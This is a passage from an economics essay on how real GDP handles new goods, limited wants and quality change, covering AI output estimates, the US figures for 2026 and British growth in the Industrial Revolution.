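| Food output grows a thousandfold | 1,000 | 66 | 74 |
| Quartets disappear | 1,000 | 0 | 1.11 |

Real GDP would have risen from 1 to 1,000 without the detour through quartets. With the detour, it rises by 11%, although people end up with the same goods. Nearly all the growth in food took place while food was 1/67 of spending.

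This is another example of path dependence. The earlier one, with one person who buys only apples and another who buys only brass, relied on people having different tastes. Here everyone is identical, tastes never change and the chaining is continuous, so the problem comes entirely from preferences that are not homothetic, and better data could not remove it.

### A good that goes in and out of fashion

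Changing tastes can make a chained index drift even if quantities return to where they began. Suppose hats are in fashion and account for 10% of spending. Hat output doubles while everything else stays the same. Hats then go out of fashion, their price collapses, and their share of spending falls to 1%. Finally, hat output halves.

If a statistician weights each change by the share at the time, the doubling adds 10% to real GDP and the halving subtracts 0.5%. Real GDP ends up about 9.5% higher (1.10 × 0.995 = 1.0945), although people have what they had at the start. Part of this increase comes from treating the doubling and the halving as single steps. Continuous chaining reduces it to 6.4% (2^0.09 = 1.064), but shortening the links cannot remove the remaining drift. Ten such fashions in a row would raise real GDP by 87%, even with continuous chaining.

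The quartets distort GDP because a person with fixed tastes values goods differently when richer. The hats distort it because tastes change, so the gain depends on which tastes economists apply. A person who dislikes hats gained little from the doubling, while a person who loves them lost a lot from the halving.

Baqaee and Burstein found the same problem in the Covid-19 recession, when household spending shifted towards certain sectors just as prices in those sectors rose. They point out that the change in real GDP over such a period can depend on whether demand or supply changes first, even if the economy ends up in the same state.

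### Exponential growth from a steady trickle of new goods

New goods can also make measured growth look more impressive than the changes in individual goods. In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2023), real GDP grows exponentially even though the number of new goods per year is constant and no good's quantity or quality grows exponentially.

Horii wanted to solve a puzzle in growth theory. American GDP per person has grown at a nearly constant rate since about 1830. The standard models can reproduce this only if existing knowledge makes new discoveries easier to exactly the right degree, and studies of individual industries find a much weaker effect. Horii's theory does not need that coincidence. It has three conditions:

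1. Producers keep introducing new goods.
2. The price of each good, adjusted for quality, falls relative to newer goods as it ages.
3. Very old goods take only a limited share of spending.

Let p(τ) and x(τ) be the price and quantity of a good of age τ, with the price of the newest good held constant, and let T be the age at which production ends. Long-run growth is then

g = −∫ x dp / ∫ p x dτ

with both integrals running over the life of a good. The numerator adds up what buyers save as the price falls. The denominator is total spending on the good over its life.

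Suppose people spend the same amount on a good every year for 40 years while its price halves and its quantity doubles, and then producers stop making it. The formula gives growth of ln 2/40, or 1.7% a year. After 400 years, real GDP is 1,024 times as high, yet people consume the same number of goods in the same quantities as at the start, though the goods themselves are different. The formula also reproduces the 400% growth in Trammell's model, where the numerator is 1 and the denominator is ¼.

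Whether a 1,024-fold increase exaggerates the benefit depends on how much people value the new goods. If new goods were only new fashions, people would be no better off and all the measured growth would be drift. But if new goods meet needs that the old ones could not, the gain may be larger than GDP suggests. Horii asks whether a reader would agree to live 200 years ago with an arbitrarily large budget. For someone who refuses, perhaps because no money could then buy effective medicine, the gain since then exceeds any finite multiple of income. Horii therefore concludes that real GDP tends to understate the gains, because it captures only part of the benefit of new goods.

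A constant growth rate is weak evidence that anything physical is growing exponentially. Real GDP could double every few decades because people keep moving to new goods, each of which improves modestly.

### The rise and fall of industries

If wants are limited, an industry's share of spending should rise while its product is scarce and fall once people have enough. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, found this pattern in employment records from the American cotton textile, steel and car industries. Each industry added workers for decades while productivity rose quickly, then shed them as productivity kept rising. Car employment peaked almost a century after textile employment.

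Bessen explains the pattern by supposing that each buyer has many possible uses for a good, some more valuable than others. People will pay a high price for a first set of clothes, but they buy curtains only when cloth is cheap. When the price is high, most uses are still too expensive, so a small price cut brings in many new purchases. Further cuts add few purchases once the price is low, because people have already met most of their needs.

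The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in purchases for each 1% fall in price. When a good gets cheaper, spending on it rises if this elasticity is above one and falls if it is below one, as with the elasticity of substitution. Bessen's rough estimates start far above one and end near zero.

| | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
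| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more workers. The broadwoven textile industry employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 but only 16,000 by 2011.

These records measure jobs, while GDP weights depend on spending. In Bessen's model the two move together. Competition keeps the price equal to the cost of labour, so employment equals spending divided by the wage. In real industries, imports and machinery weaken this link. Textile employment fell below the model's prediction after 1995, and steel employment after 1982, as foreign competition grew.

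The pattern could also explain why the share of business income paid for the use of information technology rose in the late 1990s and has fallen since. The elasticity may have dropped as businesses met their needs.

Bessen's history of three industries shows that demand becomes satiated, but it gives less support to the idea that people move on to new goods because they have had enough of the old ones. Each industry took off after a particular invention: the power loom in 1814, the Bessemer steel process in 1856 and Henry Ford's assembly line in 1913. Bessen considers that timing a poor fit for theories in which demand for one product rises because the market for another is saturated.

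### Is this the Baumol effect under another name?

Jess Riedel, commenting on Trammell's 2025 post, argued that the surprising result comes from the shape of the utility function and has little to do with automation or new products. Riedel kept the same preferences but assumed that people could always have made good 2. Productivity in good 1 grows at a rate r₁ and productivity in good 2 at a slower rate r₂. At first people want only good 1. Once they have enough of it, they start buying good 2, and growth becomes

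g = r₂ + (r₁ − r₂)e^(−r₂t)

where t is the time since they began buying it. With rates of 5% and 1%, growth slides from 5% towards 1%, and nobody has invented anything. This is the Baumol effect.

Trammell agreed that the mechanism was basically the same but thought the usual argument overlooked how growth could slow even if machines made everything. The technology that automated existing production might also introduce new goods that improve slowly. People who expect the Baumol effect to limit growth from AI normally point instead to goods that only humans can make, such as handicrafts, and others reply that no such good seems important enough.

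Riedel doubted that automation would slow growth by introducing new goods. Automation usually means making existing things more efficiently, and Riedel could think of hardly any product that people could never make without full automation. If people could eventually make the new goods without it, those goods would have slowed growth anyway, and past growth would be a reasonable guide to growth after automation. Riedel thought asking what people will want would teach us more than guessing what machines will invent.

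Trammell accepted the narrower definition of automation and added "new goods" to the title. But Trammell argued that the timing of the slowdown need not be a coincidence if the same advances bring both automation and new goods. At 30% growth, the economy would also become several orders of magnitude larger within a few decades, well beyond anything we have observed, and preferences could change the growth rate at any point along the way. Even so, Trammell would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the boost from automation, and noted that fast-improving new goods would add to that boost.

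Riedel is right that the formula for growth treats a new good the same as an old one that nobody wanted yet. Whether a wave of inventions will slow growth depends on how quickly producers improve at making the new goods, which neither of them claimed to know. Karthik Tadepalli, another commenter, suggested looking at how producers make these goods. New products have often needed a lot of labour, and Tadepalli expected no slowdown if future products were made mainly by machines.

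### Correcting growth for rising incomes

Economists can correct measured growth for nonhomothetic preferences by calculating what each year's living standard would cost at one fixed set of prices. This is difficult because nobody observes what today's consumers would have bought at 1955 prices.

A chained index weights price changes in the 1950s by what people bought then. Baqaee and Burstein's index instead weights them by what people with today's tastes and living standards would have bought at 1950s prices. They calculate those purchases from today's expenditure shares and elasticities of substitution, which show how the shares would change at other prices. They don't need separate estimates of how demand responds to income, because today's shares already reflect today's incomes.

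Suppose one sector grows by 3% a year and another does not grow at all. As people get richer, the growing sector's share of spending falls steadily from 60% to 20%, and relative prices have no effect on the shares. With the original shares, growth would be 1.8% a year. A chained index uses the shares at each date, which average 40%, and gives 1.2%. Today's consumers would have spent 20% on the growing sector at every date, so a index corrected to use their shares gives 0.6%. The shift in spending therefore lowers measured growth by 0.6 points in the chained index and 1.2 points in the corrected one.

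Baqaee and Burstein applied this reasoning to American TFP from 1947 to 2014.

| | TFP growth, 1947–2014 |
|---|---|
| With the industry mix of 1947 | 78% |
| As measured, with chaining | 60% |
| Corrected, if only incomes and tastes changed the mix | 47% |

Baqaee and Burstein conclude that if incomes or tastes caused the shift between industries, the Baumol effect is about twice as important for welfare as it is in the chained figures. If relative prices caused all of it, the measured 60% needs no correction. Comin and colleagues attributed most of the shift in employment between broad sectors to income, so the right figure would be closer to 47%. Baqaee and Burstein also applied the method to product-level data on consumer goods, and estimated that standard price indices understated inflation for people with current tastes by a total of about 4% between 2004 and 2019.

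Jaravel and Lashkari (2024), in *Measuring Growth in Consumer Welfare with Income-Dependent Preferences*, avoid elasticities by comparing households with different incomes. In the base year, each household's real consumption equals its spending. They measure how inflation from that year to the next differs for rich and poor households, and use the difference to convert the next year's spending into base-year money. They repeat this year by year to cover the whole period.

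In the United States, prices rose by 875% between 1955 and 2019 for the goods bought by the poorest households, and by 700% for those bought by the richest. Uncorrected real consumption per household grew by 270%, or 2.07% a year. At 2019 prices, the correction reduces this growth to 232%, or 1.89% a year. This difference of 0.18 percentage points a year is larger than the 0.11-point gap between growth measured with Laspeyres and Paasche indices.

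The direction of the correction depends on which period's prices are used, so even perfect data would not give a single corrected growth rate. Jaravel and Lashkari illustrate this with an economy of burgers and mobile phones, in which richer people spend more of their budget on phones and phones become relatively cheaper. At today's prices, the conventional measure overstates growth, because people in the past mostly wanted burgers, which were then relatively cheap, and so were less poor than they seem. At the old prices, it understates growth, because people came to want phones just as phones became cheap.

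Both methods make strong assumptions. Baqaee and Burstein's method needs reliable elasticities of substitution and treats consumers as identical. Jaravel and Lashkari assume that households have the same underlying preferences, apart from observable differences such as age, so that a rich household's behaviour shows how a poor one would behave with more money. *Aggregate Productivity with Heterogeneous Agents* (Baqaee and Burstein, 2026) drops the assumption of identical consumers. It measures the gain from a change by the labour and other resources that would be left over if the winners fully compensated the losers.

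The corrections are far smaller than the distortions in Trammell's examples, but they aren't a direct test of those examples. Baqaee and Burstein assume that prices and quantities are complete and correctly measured, and they set aside new goods. Their method can account for a shift in spending from food to concerts when both are already on sale. But before the first quartet, no amount of money could have bought a performance, so the gain from the quartet's invention has no finite value when measured at the prices of that time.

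## How statisticians record new and improved products, including AI

Limited wants and new goods would make real GDP growth hard to interpret even with perfect data. Statisticians also have to estimate how much better this year's phones are than last year's, and decide how to treat products that are free or that nobody sold before. Any mistakes they make here are errors in measuring real GDP rather than faults in the concept, and better data could correct them.

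An error in a good's deflator affects real GDP growth in proportion to the good's expenditure share. Suppose a good has a 2% share and its quality-adjusted price falls 10% a year, but its deflator stays flat. Statisticians then understate growth in the quantity of that good by about 11 percentage points a year, and real GDP growth by about 0.2 points.

### Adjusting prices for quality

If a shop replaces a $1,000 laptop with a $1,050 model that has twice the memory, a statistician has to decide how much of the extra $50 is inflation. Hedonic adjustment treats the laptop as a bundle of features and estimates what buyers pay for each. The statistician collects prices and specifications for many models and fits an equation such as

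ln(price) = a + b₁ × memory + b₂ × processor speed + … + time effect

The coefficients b₁ and b₂ measure how much more buyers pay for better specifications, and the time effect measures how the price of a fixed specification changes over time. If the estimated value of the extra memory is $150, buying the new laptop is equivalent to buying the old one for $900. The quality-adjusted price has therefore fallen by 10%, even though the shop charges more for the new laptop.

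The US consumer price index for computers, which adjusts for quality in this way, fell by about three-quarters between 2005 and 2018. As Conversable Economist explains, this figure refers to a computer with 2005 specifications, which few shoppers in 2018 would have wanted, and does not mean that people paid three-quarters less for a computer.

Hedonic adjustment requires measurable features, which many services lack. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) announced new methods for several of these services. BEA replaced the consumer price index for legal services because the index had recently been erratic, and it built a broader index for consumer software. For portfolio management, BEA now estimates the quantity of services from industry employment data. If the same number of advisers used AI to serve twice as many clients, a quantity that only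 tracked employment would not rise.

### The price of light

Even good hedonic methods compare models of the same product, so they miss gains when a different product replaces it. Nordhaus studied this problem for lighting in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996). Conventional price indices followed the prices of candles, then lamp oil, gas and electricity. But households buy all of these to get light, so Nordhaus calculated the price of a fixed amount of light. He needed data on the efficiency of lamps going back to antiquity, and he collected some of it at home by burning sesame oil in a Roman lamp and measuring the light with a meter.

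A 100-watt filament bulb gives off 1,000 lumen-hours of light in roughly 40 minutes. To buy that much light, a Babylonian worker had to work more than 40 hours, a worker in 1800 more than five hours, and an American in 1992 less than half a second. Conventional indices overstated the rise in the price of light between 1800 and 1992 by a factor of roughly a thousand, or about 3.6% a year. Much of the error arose when people changed technologies. If statisticians add kerosene to the index at its current price and track it only from then on, the index omits what households saved by switching from candles.

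Households spend little on lighting, so even this error hardly affects total growth. If lighting is 1% of spending, the effect is about 0.04 percentage points a year. Nordhaus argued that similar errors had occurred across much of the economy, wherever products had changed as radically as lamps, and that official figures therefore miss a large part of the rise in living standards since 1800. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence on light, because candles and bulbs can both be measured in lumens, but there is no similar unit for comparing a stagecoach with an aeroplane.

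### What a new good is worth when it arrives

A product that does a new job has no earlier price to compare with. Economists instead use its reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would buy it. They treat the product as if it had been available at that price before its launch, so the launch counts as an ordinary fall in price.

Suppose a household spends $1,000 a month on goods that cost $1 each. A company then starts selling mobile calls at $40 an hour. The household would buy none at $100 an hour, and it buys one more hour for each $10 cut from that price. At $40, it therefore buys six hours for $240 and spends the remaining $760 on other goods. Total spending is still $1,000 and no existing price has changed, so the official method shows no growth.

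But the household has gained. It would have paid almost $100 for the first hour and just over $40 for the last. Its consumer surplus, the difference between what it would have paid and what it did pay, is half of $60 times six, or $180, which is equivalent to an 18% larger budget. A Fisher index that uses $100 as the earlier price of calls gives growth of 16.6%, close to the right answer. The growth is therefore missed because the earlier price is missing, not because the index formula is wrong.

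Nobody observes that price, because it lies outside the range at which anyone has sold the product. Hausman dealt with this in *Cellular Telephone, New Products, and the CPI* (1999) by estimating how subscriptions responded to price across American cities. Extending the demand curve in a straight line from the observed price up to the point of zero sales gives

consumer surplus = spending / (2 × price elasticity of demand)

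The household's elasticity at $40 is two-thirds, and $240 divided by twice that, or four-thirds, is $180. Real demand curves usually bend outwards, because a few people would pay a great deal, so the straight line gives a cautious estimate.

Mobile service began in the United States in 1983, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) left it out of the consumer price index until 1998. The official index for telephone services rose by about 1.0% a year between 1988 and 1996. Hausman found that with mobile phones included, it would have fallen by about 1.3% a year, a bias of 2.3 percentage points. Two mistakes contributed to this bias. The statisticians had no reservation price for mobile service, and they missed the ordinary price cuts of its first fifteen years, which they could have captured by adding it to the index sooner.

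### Free products

A free product has an expenditure share of zero, so no increase in its use can affect real GDP growth. This zero weight is about right for the last minute someone spends on a search engine, because people keep using a free product until another minute is worth no more to them than the time it takes. But the accounts also wrongly leave out the value of the earlier minutes, which may be large. If a free encyclopedia replaces a paid one, measured consumption can even fall.

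Free products still appear indirectly in the statistics. Advertisers pay for search engines and recover the cost in the prices of what they sell. Subscribers and investors cover much of the cost of chatbots. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) report in *Making AI Count* that OpenAI's standard paid service had 15.5 million subscribers in May 2025, compared with about 400 million weekly users. More than 96% of users therefore added nothing to household consumption through subscriptions. Statisticians could count the cost of serving free users as consumption, value the free version at the price of a paid one, or ask people what the service is worth to them.

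Brynjolfsson, Collis, Diewert and colleagues (2025) took the last approach in *GDP-B*. Their measure, also called GDP-B, adds consumers' benefits from new and free goods to GDP. In their main American experiment, they offered Facebook users money to give up the service for a month. They varied the sum at random between participants and carried out some of the offers, so people had a reason to answer honestly. The median user wanted about $42 a month in 2017. Counting the benefits of Facebook would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth since 2003.

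Some other valuations in the project were surprisingly high. In a laboratory in the Netherlands, the median participant wanted about €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month. Part of that sum is compensation for being unreachable while one's friends still use the app. If everyone lost WhatsApp at once, they would move to another service together and lose much less. Adding up valuations of single services can also understate their combined value, because a person with two good map applications would want little money to give up either one but much more to give up both.

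### Does mismeasurement explain the productivity slowdown?

American productivity growth slowed sharply after about 2004, just as smartphones and free online services spread. Two studies tested and rejected the explanation that productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace but statisticians had failed to record it.

Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, recalculated growth with better deflators for computers, communications equipment and software. Statisticians had understated the improvement in this equipment both after 2004 and before, when productivity grew faster. Because American factories made more of the equipment in the earlier period, the errors hid more domestic output then, and correcting them made the slowdown in output per hour slightly worse. Byrne and colleagues also argued that most of the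 benefit of free services comes in people's own time, so it raises well-being without making businesses more productive.

*Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2017) estimates how much output the statistics would have to miss to explain the slowdown. US output per hour grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015. Without the slowdown, US output in 2015 would have been roughly $3 trillion higher. Even the largest estimate of consumer surplus from internet services was only about a third of that. Productivity growth also slowed in dozens of other rich countries, and the slowdown was no greater in those that produced or used more information technology.

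The GDP-B estimates support this conclusion, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues want to change what countries measure. If Facebook was worth 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points of growth a year, it would take 14 to 30 services of equal value, all arriving after 2004, to close a gap of 1.5 points.

However, both studies concern a change in the error, not its size. Suppose statisticians have missed one percentage point of growth every year since 1960. This error could not explain a slowdown, because it was the same before and after, but today's output per person relative to 1960 would be nearly twice what the official figures show. The studies are strong evidence against mismeasurement as an explanation for the slowdown, but they don't show that the official figures for long-run growth are accurate.

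### An estimate of AI output

AI presents all of these difficulties because it improves fast, has new uses and comes in free versions. In *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey tried to measure how much AI the United States produces. Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who also works at the Anthropic Institute, and McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada.

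Korinek and McKelvey estimated spending on computing from projections of data centres' power use. For a given mix of chips, the amount of computing rises in step with power use, so they converted the projections into hours of work by each type of chip and multiplied these hours by rental prices. Companies do not publish how much computing goes to training new models and how much to inference, which means running finished models for users, so Korinek and McKelvey assumed an equal split.

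The deflator for inference spending, which removes the effect of price changes, uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. The data give the lowest price in each tier of benchmark performance. A chained Fisher index of these prices falls by 97% a year, so a dollar buys 35 times as much text of a given quality as it did a year earlier. But newer models also write answers about 2.2 times as long, so a dollar buys about 16 times as many answers, and the deflator falls by 94% a year. Spending on inference grew about 2.45-fold a year, so real output grew about 39-fold a year.

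For training, Korinek and McKelvey used an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. Together with more and faster chips, this made real training output grow almost ninefold a year. They put growth in the two combined at about 2,300% a year, which matches an ordinary average of the two growth factors. A geometric average, as in a Törnqvist index, would give about 1,750%.

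Korinek and McKelvey then imagined that all the data centres and AI laboratories stood on an island that trades with the human economy. The island's GDP is the value of its training and of the AI services it sells, minus the electricity and labour it imports. They assumed that companies charge 1.5 times the cost of inference computing.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
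| Computing capacity, in units of one Nvidia H100 chip | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |
| Nominal AI GDP | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |
| Real AI GDP (2023 = 100) | 100 | 2,700 | 74,445 |

The policy brief *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) reports that nominal AI GDP grew by about 145% a year, while real AI GDP grew by 2,600% in 2024 and 2,658% in 2025. It finds that algorithmic progress was the largest source of growth in AI output, ahead of new data centres and better chips.

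The nominal figures are rough but plausible. As a check, Korinek and McKelvey also estimated worldwide spending from chip sales. They find that the two methods agree after allowing for geography, and they regard this as informal support for the figures. The growth rates agree less well. Worldwide spending estimated from chip sales rose by 291% in 2024, twice the American rate.

### Why growth of 2,600% hardly shows

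In 2023 dollars, AI GDP for 2025 is $31 trillion, more than the entire nominal GDP of the United States in 2024. Like the billion-dollar telephone, this figure comes from valuing a huge quantity at prices from when there was far less of it.

AI's contribution to US growth depends on its share of spending. AI GDP was only about 0.15% of US GDP in 2023, 0.35% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all of AI's quality improvement passed directly into final output, it would have added 2 percentage points to real growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. Official growth was 2.8% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025, according to a Quartz report that predates BEA's annual revision of September 2026.

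They call these additions an upper bound, and even the bound depends on how often the weights change.

| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth factor of real AI GDP | 27.0 | 27.6 |
| Contribution to US growth, one Fisher link | 2.1 points | 5.0 points |
| Contribution to US growth, continuous chaining | 0.8 points | 1.8 points |

These contributions include any AI growth that the official figures already count. The single-link results are close to the published bound, but when a quantity grows 27-fold in a year, a single link gives too much weight to the old prices. With continuous chaining and steady growth, the average share in the first year is about 0.24%. Multiplying this by 3.3, the natural logarithm of 27, gives a contribution of 0.8 points.

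The true addition is probably smaller still, because most AI output is an intermediate good. When an insurer pays for a model to read claims, GDP includes the payment only as part of the price of insurance. If the model improves and the insurance stays the same, final output rises only if the insurer needs fewer other inputs and those inputs are used to produce something else.

Korinek and McKelvey compare AI with semiconductors, whose share of GDP stayed small and fairly stable for decades because prices fell almost as fast as output grew. Their own figures fit this comparison badly, because AI's share rose more than fivefold in two years, which means that spending grew quickly even though prices collapsed. Two more years at the same pace would bring the share to about 4%, and a given rate of improvement would count five times as much toward real GDP growth as it did in 2025.

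### From benchmark scores to economic value

Under the 94% deflator, two models count as equally good if they have similar benchmark scores. Conversable Economist objects that a 2,000% rise in quality-adjusted output need not mean a 2,000% rise in value to users, who may gain little from more speed and power beyond some point. This is correct, but the share weights already account for it, because AI's share of spending will fall if people run out of valuable uses for it.

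A more serious problem is that a cheap model may match an expensive one on a test but do worse at real work. In that case the price of a given amount of useful work has fallen by less than 94%. Purchases offer a check, because if equal scores meant equal usefulness, well-informed buyers would quickly move to the cheapest model in each tier. Buyers who keep paying more are either getting something the score leaves out, such as reliability, or wasting money. Korinek and McKelvey accept that some users choose needlessly powerful models for simple tasks, and that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain.

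The deflator also understates how fast prices fall. A new top tier of performance enters the index a month after its introduction, and only price cuts after that count. The index therefore omits the benefit of doing what no earlier model could do at any price. This omission is Hausman's missing reservation price, and it recurs with each new tier.

Even if the useful work that a dollar buys rises only fourfold a year instead of 16-fold, inference output still grows tenfold. Physical computing capacity, which can be measured without a benchmark, tripled each year. The 2,600% figure is very uncertain, but the conclusion that real AI output is growing much faster than spending on it does not depend on it.

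### Whether AI differs from semiconductors

Korinek and McKelvey accept that errors in measuring earlier digital technology were too small to explain the productivity slowdown. They don't think errors in measuring AI matter much for total growth today, but they expect them to matter more in future. Better chips and free websites were useful only when combined with human work and attention, which limited their effect on the economy, but AI may replace human labour. Its price would then depend on the wage of the person it replaces and might fall more slowly, while its share of the economy grew.

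This is a good argument for expecting faster measured growth, but a weaker one for expecting larger errors. The error in total growth is roughly the error in the AI deflator multiplied by AI's share. If AI became a substitute for labour as they describe, its share would rise, but slower price changes would also make the deflator easier to measure accurately. Replacing labour would not make AI unique either, since Jones and Tonetti attribute most American productivity growth since 1950 to machines taking over human tasks.

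The way statisticians handle a change of supplier is a stronger reason to expect larger errors. Suppose a lawyer charges a family $1,000 for a will, and an AI service later offers an equally good one for $10. If statisticians treat the two wills as the same service, they record a 99% fall in price and no change in quantity. If they classify the first as legal services and the second as software, neither price index changes. They record a $1,000 fall in real consumption of legal services and a $10 rise in real consumption of software. If the family then spends the $990 it saved on something else, measured growth is zero, because the new purchase only offsets the recorded fall. Correct accounts would count that purchase as growth, because the quantity of legal services has not changed.

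The same thing happened when kerosene replaced candles, but lighting was a small part of spending, while paid human services are a very large part. How often this error occurs will depend on whether statisticians can establish that the AI's work is as good as the professional's, which is hard in law or medicine.

### AI in the national accounts

Official statistics already include AI, but under many headings. Chips, data centres and software count as investment. A household's AI subscription counts as consumption, and a firm's counts as an intermediate input. The 2025 System of National Accounts lists AI as a distinct type of software, according to Coyle and Poquiz. A separate heading makes AI easier to find but does not by itself change GDP, since software was already part of investment.

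The new standard also treats data as an asset. Statisticians are to value it at the cost of producing it, plus a mark-up for commercial producers. This method is practical, but a collection of text becomes more valuable when better models can learn from it, while the cost of producing it stays the same. The method would also undervalue material that AI produces. If a company generated a film for almost nothing and showed it for years, the film would be recorded as nearly worthless.

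American statisticians do not yet have the data for separate AI accounts. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, by three BEA economists (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026), reports that the detailed tables behind GDP have categories for three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking but none solely for AI. There are no official AI price indices either. The paper describes how BEA could build a satellite account, a supplementary set of figures that covers one activity across all industries, as it has for the digital economy. BEA would need private data or company reports to separate AI from other chips and software, because new government surveys would take many years.

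Even complete figures on AI purchases could miss how AI changes the organisation of work. Coyle and Poquiz point out that if tables of industrial inputs had existed when steam power spread, they would have recorded more engines and more cotton, but not the move of work from homes to factories. Statisticians would have had to count factories and urban textile workers to track that move.

### American growth and productivity in 2026

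US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.5% in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.2% in the second (BEA, *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income*, 2026), then 4.3% in the third (BEA, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026).

BEA raised its first estimate of third-quarter real GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, partly because a deflator changed. *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (IANS, 2026) reported that software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment, mainly because of revised data on producer prices. BEA raised its estimate of nominal growth by 0.6 points, from 5.6% to 6.2%, so about a third of the 0.9-point revision to real growth came from lower estimates of inflation. New price data can therefore change a quarter's estimated real growth by several tenths of a point without any change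 in what companies spent.

AI appears in these figures mainly as investment. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reported that in the first estimate, investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%. This spending counts towards GDP whether or not the equipment later proves useful. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so a chip made abroad adds nothing to American GDP when a data centre installs it.

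Productivity would be better evidence that AI is changing how businesses work. *Productivity and Costs* (BLS, 2026) reports that output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, and was 2.4% higher than a year earlier. BLS had first estimated the quarterly rate at 3.6% and raised it mostly because BEA had revised output. Quarterly productivity growth is volatile, so longer averages are more informative. Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2% since 1947.

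## What real GDP shows of the Industrial Revolution

Between about 1760 and 1850, Britain acquired spinning machines, efficient steam engines, cheap iron and a railway network. If real GDP growth can reveal a technological revolution, it should reveal this one. Nobody compiled national accounts at the time, so economic historians estimate GDP from customs and excise records, parish registers, income tax assessments and later censuses. The estimates most of them used in the 1960s and 1970s showed growth surging in the early nineteenth century, but the ones they use now show a slow acceleration.

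### Old and new growth rates

Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole produced the older estimates in *British Economic Growth, 1688–1959* (1962). Around 1980, the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley independently arrived at lower figures, which they restated together in 1992. In 2015, Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published a new reconstruction, built up from the output of each sector. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) compares growth rates based on Deane and Cole's work with rates based on the 2015 reconstruction. The table also includes the Crafts–Harley figures.

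| Real GDP growth per year | Based on Deane and Cole | Crafts and Harley | Based on Broadberry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 1800–1830 | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| 1830–1860 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% (to 1856) |

Nearly all the disagreement concerns 1800–1830. GDP rose by a factor of 2.2 in those thirty years on the old figures, and by 1.6 on the newest. The population grew by about 1.4% a year, so output per person grew by roughly 1.3% a year on the old figures but only 0.2% or 0.3% on the newest. The estimate of TFP growth fell even further, from 1.3% a year to 0.2%.

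The revision also implies that Britain was already fairly rich, and fairly industrial, before the famous inventions of the Industrial Revolution. Crafts and Harley kept Deane and Cole's estimate of national income in the middle of the nineteenth century but estimated slower growth up to that point, so income in 1760 must have been higher than Deane and Cole's figures implied.

### The weight of cotton

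The dispute over industrial output was largely about cotton. In 1955 the economist Walther Hoffmann published an index showing that British industrial growth rose sharply around 1770. He had no figures for many industries and assumed they grew at the average rate of the rest. Harley pointed out in 1982 that this assumption doubled the effective weights of cotton and iron, which each went from 6% of industry to 12%.

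Between 1770 and 1815, cotton output rose 23-fold and iron output 4.5-fold, while most other industries grew by 40% to 200%. If all other industrial output doubled, yearly industrial growth would depend on the weights given to cotton and iron as follows.

| Initial weight of cotton and of iron | Growth with constant shares | Growth at 1770 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 6% each | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 12% each | 2.4% | 3.6% |

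Growth at 1770 prices is higher because of the same base-year bias that BEA later encountered with computers. Relative to other goods, a standard piece of calico cost about a fifth as much in the late 1820s as in the early 1780s. Assuming constant shares slightly understates growth, because people bought so much more cotton that its share of spending rose. If cotton's relative price fell to a fifth over these 45 years and other relative prices did not change, its weight would have risen from 6% to 12%, and a chained index would give growth of about 2.2%.

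Deane and Cole used a different method, which also exaggerated industrial growth. Harley explains in *Foundations of British Quantitative Economic History* that they measured the output of the main traded manufactures in the eighteenth century by the volume of imports and exports. Foreign trade boomed in the 1780s and 1790s, so their estimate of output accelerated. Their own industry studies should have made them suspicious, because textile output rose by only a third between 1770 and 1800, while their index of all manufacturing more than doubled.

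Cotton's weight explains only part of the revision. For the years after 1800, when the old and new GDP figures differ most, Deane and Cole deflated estimates of nominal income with a price index that Crafts calls inappropriate.

### A fast sector with a small share

Even with correct weights, textile output rose about sixfold between 1800 and 1840, or 4.6% a year. But according to *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium* (Harley 2019), textiles never accounted for more than about 15% of national income. They therefore added at most 0.7 percentage points a year to real GDP growth. Between 1770 and 1800, when wool and linen were still much larger than cotton, textiles added less than 0.15 points a year.

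The contribution to productivity was smaller still. For 1780–1860, the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey estimated that cotton added 0.18 percentage points to annual national productivity growth, and Harley estimated 0.13. Adding wool, iron, canals, railways and shipping brings McCloskey's total to 0.52 points and Harley's to 0.34.

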